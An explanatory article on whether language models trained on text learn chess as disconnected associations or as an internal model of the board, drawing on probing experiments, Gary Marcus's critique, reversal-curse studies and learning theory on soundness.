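# Do language models learn chess as disconnected facts or as a model of the game?

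## Chess notation, board states and next-token prediction

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, such as a sentence or a chess game, by computing how probable each possible continuation is. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learned from text that includes the rules of chess, opening theory and millions of game records, yet some of them have stated a rule correctly and then broken it in play. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that training on text produces many separate associations that never combine into a single representation of the board and its rules. The competing explanation is that a model can acquire a *world model* of chess, an internal representation of the position that changes with every move and determines which moves the model treats as possible. On this view, an illegal move results from an error in the representation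 or in how the model uses it, and doesn't show that the model lacks one.

### How a model learns from text

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or, in a system built for chess, the names of squares. The full list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) used a vocabulary of 77 tokens: 64 squares, ten piece symbols and three bookkeeping symbols. Its model received the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 as six tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3.

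At each point in a text the model produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, as the blog post *Pre-Training* explains, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability p that the model gave it. Over a text of T tokens the average is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

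Suppose a game record continues with a bishop moving from f1 to c4. In next-token prediction, the model is given the record up to "f1" and assigns a probability to "c4". If that probability is 0.4, the loss, which is its negative natural logarithm, is about 0.9. If it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal settings) to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this across all the data.

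*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) describes the same objective in terms of compression, where a lower loss means that the model can encode the text in a shorter code. Training therefore rewards learning any regularity in the games that shortens the code, including the rules of chess and the habits of chess players. The formula contains no term for a board, and it does not distinguish illegal moves from legal moves that nobody plays, because neither appears in the text.

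The model processes text through a stack of layers, twelve in the model of Toshniwal and colleagues. That model first converts each token into a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for every place in the text, using information from earlier places through a mechanism called attention, and the last layer's lists are used to score the possible next tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from one input to the next, so if a trained model represents the fact that a bishop now stands on c4, it has to do so in the activations. Researchers look for such facts with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict them from the activations.

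A transformer need not carry a board forward from move to move, as a blindfold player might, because its attention can reach back over the whole record at every step. Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much this access matters by limiting attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 single moves. Given the start square of the next move, a model trained on 50,000 games named a legal end square 92.9% of the time with full attention and 86.0% with the limit. With 200,000 training games, the drop was smaller, from 97.7% to 95.8%. Someone looking at the board would hardly need the early moves, but when only the moves are available, the position of a rook that left a1 on move ten and has not moved since can be found only from move ten.

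### Three ways to write down the same game

Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side, so White's king starts on e1 and Black's on e8. Here is an opening of three moves by each player, written in the three formats that matter for research on language models.

| Format | The opening | The position |
|---|---|---|
| PGN | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Bc5` | Left to be worked out |
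| UCI notation | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5` | Left to be worked out |
| FEN | `r1bqk1nr/pppp1ppp/2n5/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 4 4` | Shown |

PGN, the usual format for published games, is defined in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), written by readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess. A PGN move gives a letter for the piece and the square where it arrives. The knight is N because K is the king, and pawns have no letter. UCI notation, which comes from the chess program protocol *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, gives the start and end squares. Castling, in which the king and rook move together, is written as the king's move alone, as in e1g1. A pawn that becomes a queen gets an extra letter, as in e7e8q.

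FEN describes a position instead of a game. It lists the board row by row from the eighth to the first, with uppercase letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The first row here, `r1bqk1nr`, means a black rook on a8, an empty square, a bishop, the queen, the king, another empty square, a knight and a rook. After the pieces come the side to move (here w), the castling rights (here KQkq, kingside and queenside for each player), the en passant square (here a dash, because there is none) and two counters.

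PGN and UCI notation both record only moves, but they omit different information. The UCI move f1c4 does not name the piece, so a reader must already know that a bishop stood on f1. PGN writes the same move as Bc4, which names the bishop but not its starting square. Sometimes a reader has to apply the rules of chess to decode a PGN move. In an example from the rec.games.chess standard, White has knights on c3 and g1 that both attack e2, but a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1. PGN records the move as "Ne2" without specifying which knight moved, because only the one on g1 can legally go there. PGN does mark captures and checks, which give hints about the position that UCI lacks. Toshniwal and colleagues preferred UCI because the starting square identifies a particular piece. An experimenter can stop the record at "f1" and see which destination the model predicts for the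 bishop, whereas "B" could mean either of White's bishops.

### What a board state contains

The *board state* is everything that fixes the legal moves:

- the piece, if any, on each of the 64 squares
- the side to move
- the castling rights that each player still has
- any en passant capture now available

The last two items depend on earlier moves. Under the Laws of Chess published by FIDE, the game's international federation (2022), a player castles by moving the king two squares towards a rook and placing that rook on the square the king crossed. The player permanently loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses it on one side once that side's rook has moved. A piece between the king and rook, or an enemy attack on a square where the king starts, crosses or lands, prevents castling only temporarily. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced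 two squares and landed beside it, as if the enemy pawn had advanced only one. The capture is allowed only on the next move.

Working out the state from the moves is called *state tracking*. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduces a test of this built from ten million human games. It describes the state with 75 labels. Sixty-four describe the squares, each with 13 possible values, and the rest cover the side to move, castling, en passant and the two counters that also end a FEN line. Neither counter affects where a piece may go. One is for the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and the other numbers the moves.

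The opening above shows why the squares alone are not enough. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5, White may castle on the king's side: f1 and g1 are empty, the king and the h1 rook have not moved, and no black piece attacks the squares that matter. Suppose that the players instead step their kings forward and back, 4.Ke2 Ke7 5.Ke1 Ke8. Every piece now stands where it stood before, and it is White's turn again. Castling is illegal, and will be for the rest of the game. The first field of the FEN line is the same, character for character, and the difference lies in what follows it:

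- before the king moves: `w KQkq - 4 4`
- after them: `w - - 8 6`

The arrangement of pieces on the board is not enough to determine whether White may castle. If the king leaves e1 and later returns, White can no longer castle, even if every piece is back where it was. FIDE's rule on repeated positions treats these as two different positions because the possible moves are not the same. A model could get by in most games on a *heuristic*, a local rule that is often right without following from any general procedure, such as "castle if the king is on e1 and the squares beside it are empty". That rule fails here, and a model reading PGN or UCI notation can avoid the error only if the king's earlier moves still influence its output after the king has returned.

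### Why chess suits the question

It is hard to establish what situation ordinary prose describes, and harder still to check whether a model has tracked it. A chess record determines the state exactly, so a short program can check any answer. The record can also help classify mistakes. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that if a model is given "f1" as the starting square of a move in the opening and chooses g1 as the destination, it may have lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, since the bishop there cannot move sideways. If it chooses g2, it may have missed the pawn on that square.

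A model also cannot store all the answers. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, and after three moves by each side there are about 119 million possible sequences. The games in the 2021 experiments averaged about 75 single moves, and the largest training set held 200,000 games. The experimenters tested the model only on beginnings of games, 51 to 100 single moves long, that never occurred in training.

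A new game can still resemble old ones. People repeat openings and favour certain arrangements of pieces, so a model may do well on unseen human games by relying on these common patterns. Walker and Lyons therefore added games in which a program picks each move at random from the legal ones. These games soon reach *out-of-distribution positions*, which are legal but unlike anything in the training data. Walker and Lyons trained four kinds of network to output the full state after every move. With around 18 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each, all four got the entire state right more than 99.8% of the time on human games, compared with 92.5% to 98.1% on random games of the same lengths. The rules were the same, so the networks' accuracy on human games must have depended partly on something other than the rules. Unlike a model that learns by next-token prediction, these networks received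 the correct board as their training target.

### Stating, tracking, moving and playing well

People who say that a model "knows chess" may mean any of four abilities, which the castling example separates. A model can *state the rule* that a king which has moved may not castle. It can *track the board*, and so represent, after 5...Ke8, that White's king has moved even though it is on e1. It can *choose a legal move*, and almost any sensible move here is legal except e1g1. It can also *choose a good move*, unlike 6.Ba6, which is legal but gives away a bishop for a pawn at best.

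Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that has not kept track of the king's moves could still play 6.d3, which is legal either way, so a model can have a high *legal-move rate* (the share of proposed moves that the rules allow) and still track the game poorly. Soundness, which requires that a model never make an illegal move after any legal sequence, is a far stricter standard.

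Toshniwal and colleagues measured three of the four in one model. They randomly inserted piece letters into some of the training moves, so that at test time they could add an "N" to a game and see which square the model placed a knight on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by size of training set.

| Task | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a piece of the type that moved next | 91.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
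| Give that piece a legal end square | 88.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Give some other movable piece a legal end square | 80.4 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| Give the end square that the player chose | 33.3 | 45.9 | 54.7 |

The model learned to track pieces before it learned to move them legally, and legality lagged most for pieces that the human player had no reason to move. This fits the training objective, which barely distinguishes pointless moves from illegal ones. The last row is only a rough indicator of good play because it measures agreement with the player's move; picking a legal end square at random would agree about 20% of the time. The test also left out pawns and supplied the piece or its start square, so these figures don't show how often a model would move legally if it chose freely.

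The usual measure of good play is Elo, a rating computed from results against rated opponents. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher about 0.91. The formula applies only to ratings from the same pool of players. The PGN standard keeps separate fields for FIDE and United States Chess Federation ratings, and ratings from a website or from games between programs belong to other pools. An Elo rating also doesn't show how often a model broke the rules or how the organisers responded. In FIDE's own events a second illegal move normally loses the game, while an experimenter may ask the model to try again.

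### Two sorts of model

The model in the table cannot state a rule, because its vocabulary contains no words. It is a *transcript-trained model*, a usually small model trained from scratch only on written records of games. Claude, GPT and Gemini are *general-purpose models*, trained on text of every kind. *Pre-Training* puts the data for a leading general-purpose model in 2026 at 10 to 20 trillion tokens, of which chess can be only a tiny fraction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a shift towards heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by imitation of text) in the later stage of training, along with models that write out reasoning before they answer. A model that does this can list the pieces or copy out the position before it chooses a move, which the small chess models cannot do.

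The debate often conflates models trained only on chess transcripts with general-purpose language models, but findings about one kind can't be assumed to hold for the other. When a transcript-trained model tracks the board, it shows that next-token prediction can produce tracking if the training data are all chess and the vocabulary has one token per square. A general-purpose model had neither advantage, and its training may have done little to encourage board tracking because chess contributed so little to the total loss. When a general-purpose model makes an illegal move, it may not be tracking the board, but the cause may also be an awkward prompt, an unfamiliar notation or a failure to apply a rule that the model can recite. Most of those causes cannot arise in a network trained only on moves.

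## The argument that text yields fragments, and the reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argues in a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, that these systems lack world models. He argues that this explains many of their strangest mistakes, in chess and elsewhere. His main evidence is that general-purpose models make illegal chess moves.

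Marcus defines a world model as an internal representation of some set of entities that is "persistent, stable, updatable" and ideally up to date. A wandering ant has one because it keeps a running estimate of its location, which lets it walk straight home. A conventional chess program clearly has one, because it stores which piece is on which square and updates the record after every move. Alan Turing designed a program that worked this way in the 1940s, and Stockfish, the leading chess program today, still does.

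Marcus argues that language models extract correlations between bits of language. These correlations are enough for the opening, since a program trained on thousands of games that begin 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 can reproduce those moves from frequency alone. By the middlegame there are billions of possible positions, memorised continuations cover only a few, and the models start to make illegal moves. Their training text also includes the rules, but Marcus holds that the sentences they can produce about chess "never translate into an integrated whole".

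Marcus gives two examples. Asked whether a queen can jump a knight, ChatGPT correctly answered no and explained why, yet it made that jump in a game a reader sent him. The second example is from Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who tested OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Playing White, o3 tried to take a knight with a pawn (exd7+), which was illegal because the pawn was shielding White's king from the black queen. Acher also reported forcing o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves.

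The queen's jump broke a rule about how one piece moves, whereas the pawn capture was an ordinary pawn move, illegal only because of a queen elsewhere on the board. To reject the capture, a player has to combine the pawn's move, the king's square and the queen's line of attack. The jump itself has two possible explanations. ChatGPT may have represented the knight correctly and failed to apply a rule it could recite, or it may have lost track of the knight and applied the rule to the wrong position. Only the first would show that the rule was disconnected from play. Both errors are also single incidents from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and Marcus doesn't say how many legal moves came before them.

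### The argument in steps

Marcus doesn't number his steps. Written out, with the details of training filled in, they come to roughly this:

1. Text supplies relations among words and among moves, and only rarely the board itself.
2. Training rewards each prediction separately.
3. Nothing in the training objective requires the pieces of knowledge behind those predictions to share one representation.
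4. So they stay apart. The rule about queens, the habit of answering e4 with e5 and the memory of particular games remain separate associations.

The first premise is a fair description of the data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, all by players rated 1800 or higher. PGN files list moves without explaining the rules, while articles about the rules contain few moves. Strong players also avoid the odd positions that would expose a half-learned rule.

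The second premise is true of the formula for the loss, which has one term for each token. But every term adjusts the same weights, so a correction made for one game alters how the model processes all the others. Rewarding each prediction separately therefore doesn't imply that the model stores what it learns separately. The third premise is also true, but the fourth follows from it only if training never produces anything that the objective doesn't explicitly require. The models of Toshniwal and colleagues make that doubtful, since they usually found legal moves even for pieces that the player hadn't moved. Experiments are needed to determine whether the knowledge stays in pieces.

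If text yields only fragments, a model should play sound openings, make errors in unfamiliar middlegames, and recite rules that it doesn't apply. In *LLMs aren't world models*, the blogger yosefk describes a game that fits these predictions. He deliberately played weak moves, which a model would rarely have seen, and around move 10 the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again with a newer model, it lost track of the board by move 9.

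Middlegame errors alone are a poor test of whether a model tracks the board, because middlegame positions are both less familiar and further from the starting position. Suppose a model tracks the board but gets each update right only 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake. After 30 moves by each side, the chance that its board is still correct is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. That model would also play the opening well and make more errors later. Strange openings are a better test because they produce unfamiliar positions after only a few moves.

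*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a blog post written after GPT-4's release, describes an experiment that counts against the fragments argument. ChatGPT-3.5 faced a deliberately bizarre opening and received the full game record at every turn. It kept to the rules and gave checkmate on move 19, in a position where the mate depended on at least six black pieces. With a conversational prompt, the same model could not find a legal move by move 8. Even with the full record, in other games the model tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20 and to capture its own queen on move 33.

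The author concluded that ChatGPT has an internal representation of the board. One game can't establish that, but how often opening moves are played hardly explains the checkmate. The contrast between the two prompts shows that an illegal move under one prompt doesn't prove a lack of ability, since the weights were the same. But a defender of the fourth premise could answer that fragmented knowledge would produce the same contrast, with one set of associations for game records and another for conversation about chess.

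### Whether facts learned from text combine

Researchers have tested the fourth premise outside chess by training models on some facts and then asking for something that follows from them. The best-known failure is the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and finetuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always put the name first and others the description. After training on sentences that began with the description, the largest GPT-3 supplied the correct name for 96.7% of questions in the same order. When questions reversed the order used in training, accuracy was 0.1% or lower. The model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

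In a less controlled test about real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The experimenters didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they treated the result as tentative.

The original finding has survived later work. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that training on "A is B" reinforces the prediction of B from A, while the reverse question needs the prediction of A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that if the training data contain only the forward relation, the weights that would store the reverse relation stay at zero and the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

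Several remedies now exist. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping chosen units such as names intact. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, changed the network's design instead, on the theory that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others.

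The most relevant follow-up for the fragment view is *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which examines what changes inside a model when training improves its recall of reversed facts. Models given ordinary next-token training still scored near 0% on reversed facts. Training a model to restore hidden words raised the score on the fictitious celebrities to 45.0% for one kind of model and 86.4% for another, but the score fell back to zero when the experimenters never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. In the models' activations, a fact and its reverse lay far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from other pairs of facts. The models seem to have learned the reverse as a separate fact, although the analysis can't rule out a more complicated link between the two.

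Berglund and colleagues found no reversal curse when the fact was in the prompt. In a chess game, the moves are in the prompt, and only the rules have to come from the model's weights. The reversal curse therefore makes it plausible that a rule a model has read in prose never affects its play, but it is weak evidence that a model can't track pieces.

A lesser-known experiment in the same study bears more directly on the gap between reciting a statement and applying it. The experimenters finetuned Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with that answer", with worked examples for most of them. They then asked the questions whose examples they had held back. The models gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction named the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it named the answer first. A model can thus act on a statement in its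 training text, at least when it has seen similar statements followed and the statement presents information in the order the model will use it.

Other finetuning studies connect statements and behaviour in both directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that was finetuned on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. In the other direction, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how a model finetuned on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure.

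Chess also requires a model to infer a general rule from many separate records. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by finetuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", with no known city closer than 2,000 kilometres. No single document identified the place. When asked to name the city, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. In another task, each document gave one input and one output of a simple function, such as x + 14, named with a random string of letters. The finetuned models could often write down the function and could also invert it, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. The paper attributes this to the functions being simple and the model already knowing from earlier training how to invert a function.

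That explanation also fits the results of *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025). Models generally used information more flexibly when it was in the prompt, but finetuned models could sometimes reverse a fact if it belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Together, the studies suggest that models combine scattered facts when a regularity connects them, but not when the link is arbitrary, like that between an invented name and an invented film. The rules of chess are regular, which favours the reply to Marcus.

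In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, however, the models struggled with more complex functions and did poorly when the data mixed two functions without naming them. On composing functions, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even after practice at composing others. Chess requires this kind of combination, since whether a move is legal depends on how the piece moves, what stands in its way and whether the king is safe.

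### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) offer a more precise version of the idea that knowledge comes in pieces. They call a representation *fractured* when a network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, each active in different contexts, and *entangled* when mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations with both faults.

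The main experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so an experimenter can display the activity of every neuron as an image. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting those they liked, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps and is also used to train language models. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight warps the picture.

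Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why. The model may have merged its ways of adding into one, or it may have more cases covered. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. The tasks aren't quite the same, because the replacement words also have to make a grammatical sentence.

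This hypothesis is less sweeping than Marcus's claim. A fractured network can give the correct output for every case in its domain, just as the copied skull matches the original in every pixel. Under this hypothesis, a chess model could track the board but update it through a patchwork of heuristics. Kumar and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello as an example. They expect such networks to perform worse where data are sparse, which in chess would mean rare rules and random positions.

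### Why prediction might produce a board

The reply to Marcus starts from the same training objective. Since a model can't store every game, it often has to predict moves after sequences it has never seen. How likely a move is depends mostly on the position, and many sequences lead to the same position. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 gives the same board as 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5. A model that works out the position can use what it learned from one sequence when it sees the other, while a model that stores associations with sequences has to learn each separately.

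A board and general rules for moving the pieces are therefore a compact way to predict a huge number of moves. If this method also takes fewer of the network's resources than any other it can learn, gradient descent may lead to it even though the objective doesn't include a board. This is the compression argument, which adds a possibility missing from the fourth premise, that a representation can be useful for the objective without being required by it.

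The training pressure against illegal moves is easy to calculate. If a model puts a share ε of its probability on illegal moves, redistributing that share among the legal moves in proportion to their existing probabilities would lower the loss on each move by −ln(1 − ε). With ε at 5%, this is a worthwhile reduction of about 0.05 per move. The reduction is much smaller for a rare error, such as castling after the king has moved and come back. Suppose this situation arises once in 10,000 moves and the model then puts 30% of its probability on illegal castling. Correcting the error would lower the average loss by 0.36/10,000, or less than 0.00004. Learning any of thousands of other regularities would lower the loss more for the same effort. The incentive is smaller still in a general-purpose model, because chess is a tiny part of its training data.

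So the compression argument gives good reason to expect a model to learn a usable internal board, but little reason to expect a perfect one. A commenter on the ChatGPT chess post argues that a model trained to predict moves keeps only the parts of the position that help prediction. The same discussion suggests that PGN's marks for captures and checks might slow learning. These hints might help a model build a board, or they might provide shortcuts that let it do without one for a long time. The commenter guesses that the model would eventually learn a board, given enough data and computation.

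Kumar and colleagues object that compactness doesn't guarantee a well-organised representation, and the skull network does produce perfect output from disorderly parts. It isn't a close parallel to a language model learning chess, though. The skull network was trained on every pixel of the only picture it had to draw, so it never had to handle an unseen case, and the compression argument depends mainly on such cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on trillions of skulls might come to represent symmetry once instead of many times, but also that more examples might only produce more fracture with a lower loss.

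An older reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, proposes that people too have world models only in the sense that their messy patterns of thought, when they work well, approximate a clean formalism. If so, occasional absurd errors can't show that a world model is missing. This argument is weaker for chess, where Marcus can reply that no experienced player would jump a queen over a knight.

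### Othello and the missing data structure

Marcus writes that the only solid evidence he has seen of a world model inside a network is the 2023 Othello work, and that as far as he knows nobody has systematically derived one anywhere else, including in more complicated games. This was already out of date for chess, because Adam Karvonen had reported in January 2024 that he could read the board from the activations of a small chess model. Marcus's claim still holds in a narrower form, since both models were trained on game transcripts and neither result shows that a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT tracks a chessboard.

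Marcus also argues that nobody can point to a data structure inside a language model that stores everything about one person or one chessboard. That is true of the program as its engineers wrote it. He concludes that the model contains no explicit model of the world, and in places he drops the word "explicit". But his definition requires only a stable, updatable representation, not a labelled location. A JPEG file doesn't list the colours of its pixels, yet a fixed procedure recovers a good approximation of each. If a fixed procedure recovers the piece on every square from a model's activations, and changing those activations changes the moves accordingly, the model represents the board in any sense that matters for play.

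The word "persistent" is harder to apply. If a transformer rebuilds the board from the record at each step, whether that board counts as persistent is partly a question of definition. Marcus half concedes this in a footnote about a rival definition, which counts any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action as a world model. He allows that perhaps any sort of model would qualify if "state" is read broadly enough.

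Another of Marcus's notes weakens the argument from errors. In it he mentions work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode a small set of simple propositions faithfully without decoding them faithfully. Marcus suspects that encoding fails too once the propositions become more complex. But if a model can represent something correctly and still give a wrong answer, we can't tell from an illegal move alone whether encoding or decoding failed. His examples support the claim in his title, that models fail to induce *robust* world models, much better than the claim that they have none.

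In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus has since welcomed reports that this OpenAI model builds symbolic world models as it solves unfamiliar puzzle environments in a test called ARC-AGI-3. In one environment, it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms in an explicit data structure. Marcus calls the post very tentative and says the key question is how robust the ability is. A model that can write such notes could also write down a chess position and update it, which would make up for a poor internal board. Legal play is therefore weaker evidence about the internal representation of a model that reasons in writing than about that of a model that answers immediately.

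### What each view predicts

The table separates Marcus's view from two versions of the reply because a model that tracks the board and one that uses a collection of heuristics can look alike in ordinary games. The last row applies only to models that have learned several notations. For the first two rows, the fairest tests use models that don't write out the position before they answer.

| Test | Separate associations | One tracked board | A board kept by a patchwork |
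|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and interventions | Probes fail in unfamiliar games, or find a board that has no effect on the moves | Probes find the board in unfamiliar games, and changing a square changes the legal moves to match | Probes usually find the board, but changes to it work only in some situations |
| Rule tests | Legal moves in common positions, and a steep fall in random ones | Similar legality in common and random positions of the same length | High legality overall, with errors concentrated in rare combinations of rules |
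| One position in PGN, UCI notation and FEN | Answers vary with how common each format was in training | The same answers, once the model has read the format correctly | Good answers in familiar formats, with different mistakes in each |

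## What theory says about learning rules from example games

The compression argument explains why a model might learn the rules of chess from game records, but two obstacles could prevent it. The records might not contain enough information to determine the rules, and a network with a fixed number of layers might be unable to do the computation the rules require. Theorists have studied both obstacles, mostly without chess in mind.

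### Soundness and completeness

The formal definition of soundness used here comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Let s be a sequence of moves and W(s) the set of moves that the rules allow next. The sequence is legal if the rules allowed each of its moves at the time. A model M gives each possible next move a a probability M(a | s), and a *decoding policy* turns these probabilities into one chosen move, m(s). The simplest policy, called greedy, picks the most probable move. The model is *sound* if

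m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s with W(s) ≠ ∅

The last condition excludes checkmate and stalemate, where no legal move exists. One illegal move after one legal sequence, however odd, is enough to disprove soundness.

Soundness depends on the decoding policy as well as the model. Suppose a model gives 30% of its probability to one legal move and spreads the other 70% over illegal moves, none of which gets more than 10%. A greedy policy, which always picks the most probable move, plays the legal move, but a policy that samples moves according to their probabilities plays an illegal one 70% of the time. The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can't be strictly sound.

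*Completeness* concerns the opposite error, ruling out legal moves. A model that never castles, for example, could be sound but incomplete. A single chosen move can't reveal this error, so the definition needs the set A(s) of all moves that the model treats as possible. The model is complete if W(s) ⊆ A(s) for every legal s. If A(s) also contains no illegal moves, the two sets are equal and the model's rules are exactly those of chess.

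In practice, A(s) is hard to determine because a language model outputs probabilities, not a list of permitted moves. An experimenter can count every move with a probability above, say, 1% as permitted, but the result depends on the threshold. Balogh and Jelasity tested soundness, which needs no threshold, and found that none of their 24 chess models was sound.

### Identifying the rules and merely obeying them

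Mark Gold introduced a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1967, and *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reviews and extends it. In this model, a language is any set of strings, such as the set of legal chess games in UCI notation. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one. The adversary then shows the learner strings from that language in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language the adversary picked. It gets no feedback on its guesses and sees no strings from outside the language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

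Gold proved that no learner can eventually settle on the right answer for every list of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the proof with sets of integers, simplified here. The candidates are "all integers", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on. An adversary shows the learner −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses "from −1 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the truth. The adversary then shows −2 and continues until the learner guesses "from −2 up". If the adversary repeats this forever, every integer appears, so the true answer is "all integers", and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

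A learner cannot discover from examples of legal games that its guess at the rules allows too much. Consider a hypothetical game, chess-plus, which is identical to chess except that a king that has moved and returned to its starting square may still castle. Every legal game of chess is also legal in chess-plus, so a learner that settled on chess-plus would never see a game that contradicted its guess.

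Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier task, in which the learner must produce new strings that belong to the language but doesn't have to identify it. With the integers this is easy, since any number larger than one already shown is safe whichever candidate is true. They prove that some algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After t examples, the method takes the first t candidates and discards those that the examples contradict. Of those left, it finds the ones contained in every remaining candidate earlier on the list, and generates from the last of these. From some point on, that candidate contains only strings of the true language, although the learner can never tell when it has reached that point. The method avoids getting stuck on chess-plus because it chooses stricter rules that still fit the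 examples.

The algorithm may end up producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language. In chess, this could mean playing the same few openings forever. That would not be enough for soundness, which requires a legal reply to every legal sequence, including those the model would never have produced. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner completes it, which is closer to a chess model facing an opponent.

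Balogh and Jelasity cite these results as showing that a sound and complete model is impossible to learn from samples, while a sound one is at least possible in theory. But Gold's theorem applies to families of candidate languages, and no single language is unlearnable in this sense. If the family is finite, a learner can always identify the right language in the limit. Gold's theorem doesn't rule out a network learning the real rules of chess exactly, if its design and training happened to favour them over all similar rules.

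The positive theorem tells us just as little about a trained network. Its learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate on the list, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights and has no such list. For infinite lists, learning "in the limit" also means only that the errors eventually stop, not that they stop within a set number of games. Both theorems assume the worst possible order of examples and ignore how often each one occurs. In real training data, those frequencies carry information that Gold's learner couldn't use. If kings return to e1 in thousands of games and never castle afterwards, the absence suggests a rule against it.

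### Why good games are poor evidence about the rules

Frequencies help only if players would have made the missing moves had they been legal. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5, f3f5 is illegal because a knight can't go straight ahead, while f3g5 is legal but lets Black's queen take the knight for nothing. Strong players make neither move, and records of their games don't show why.

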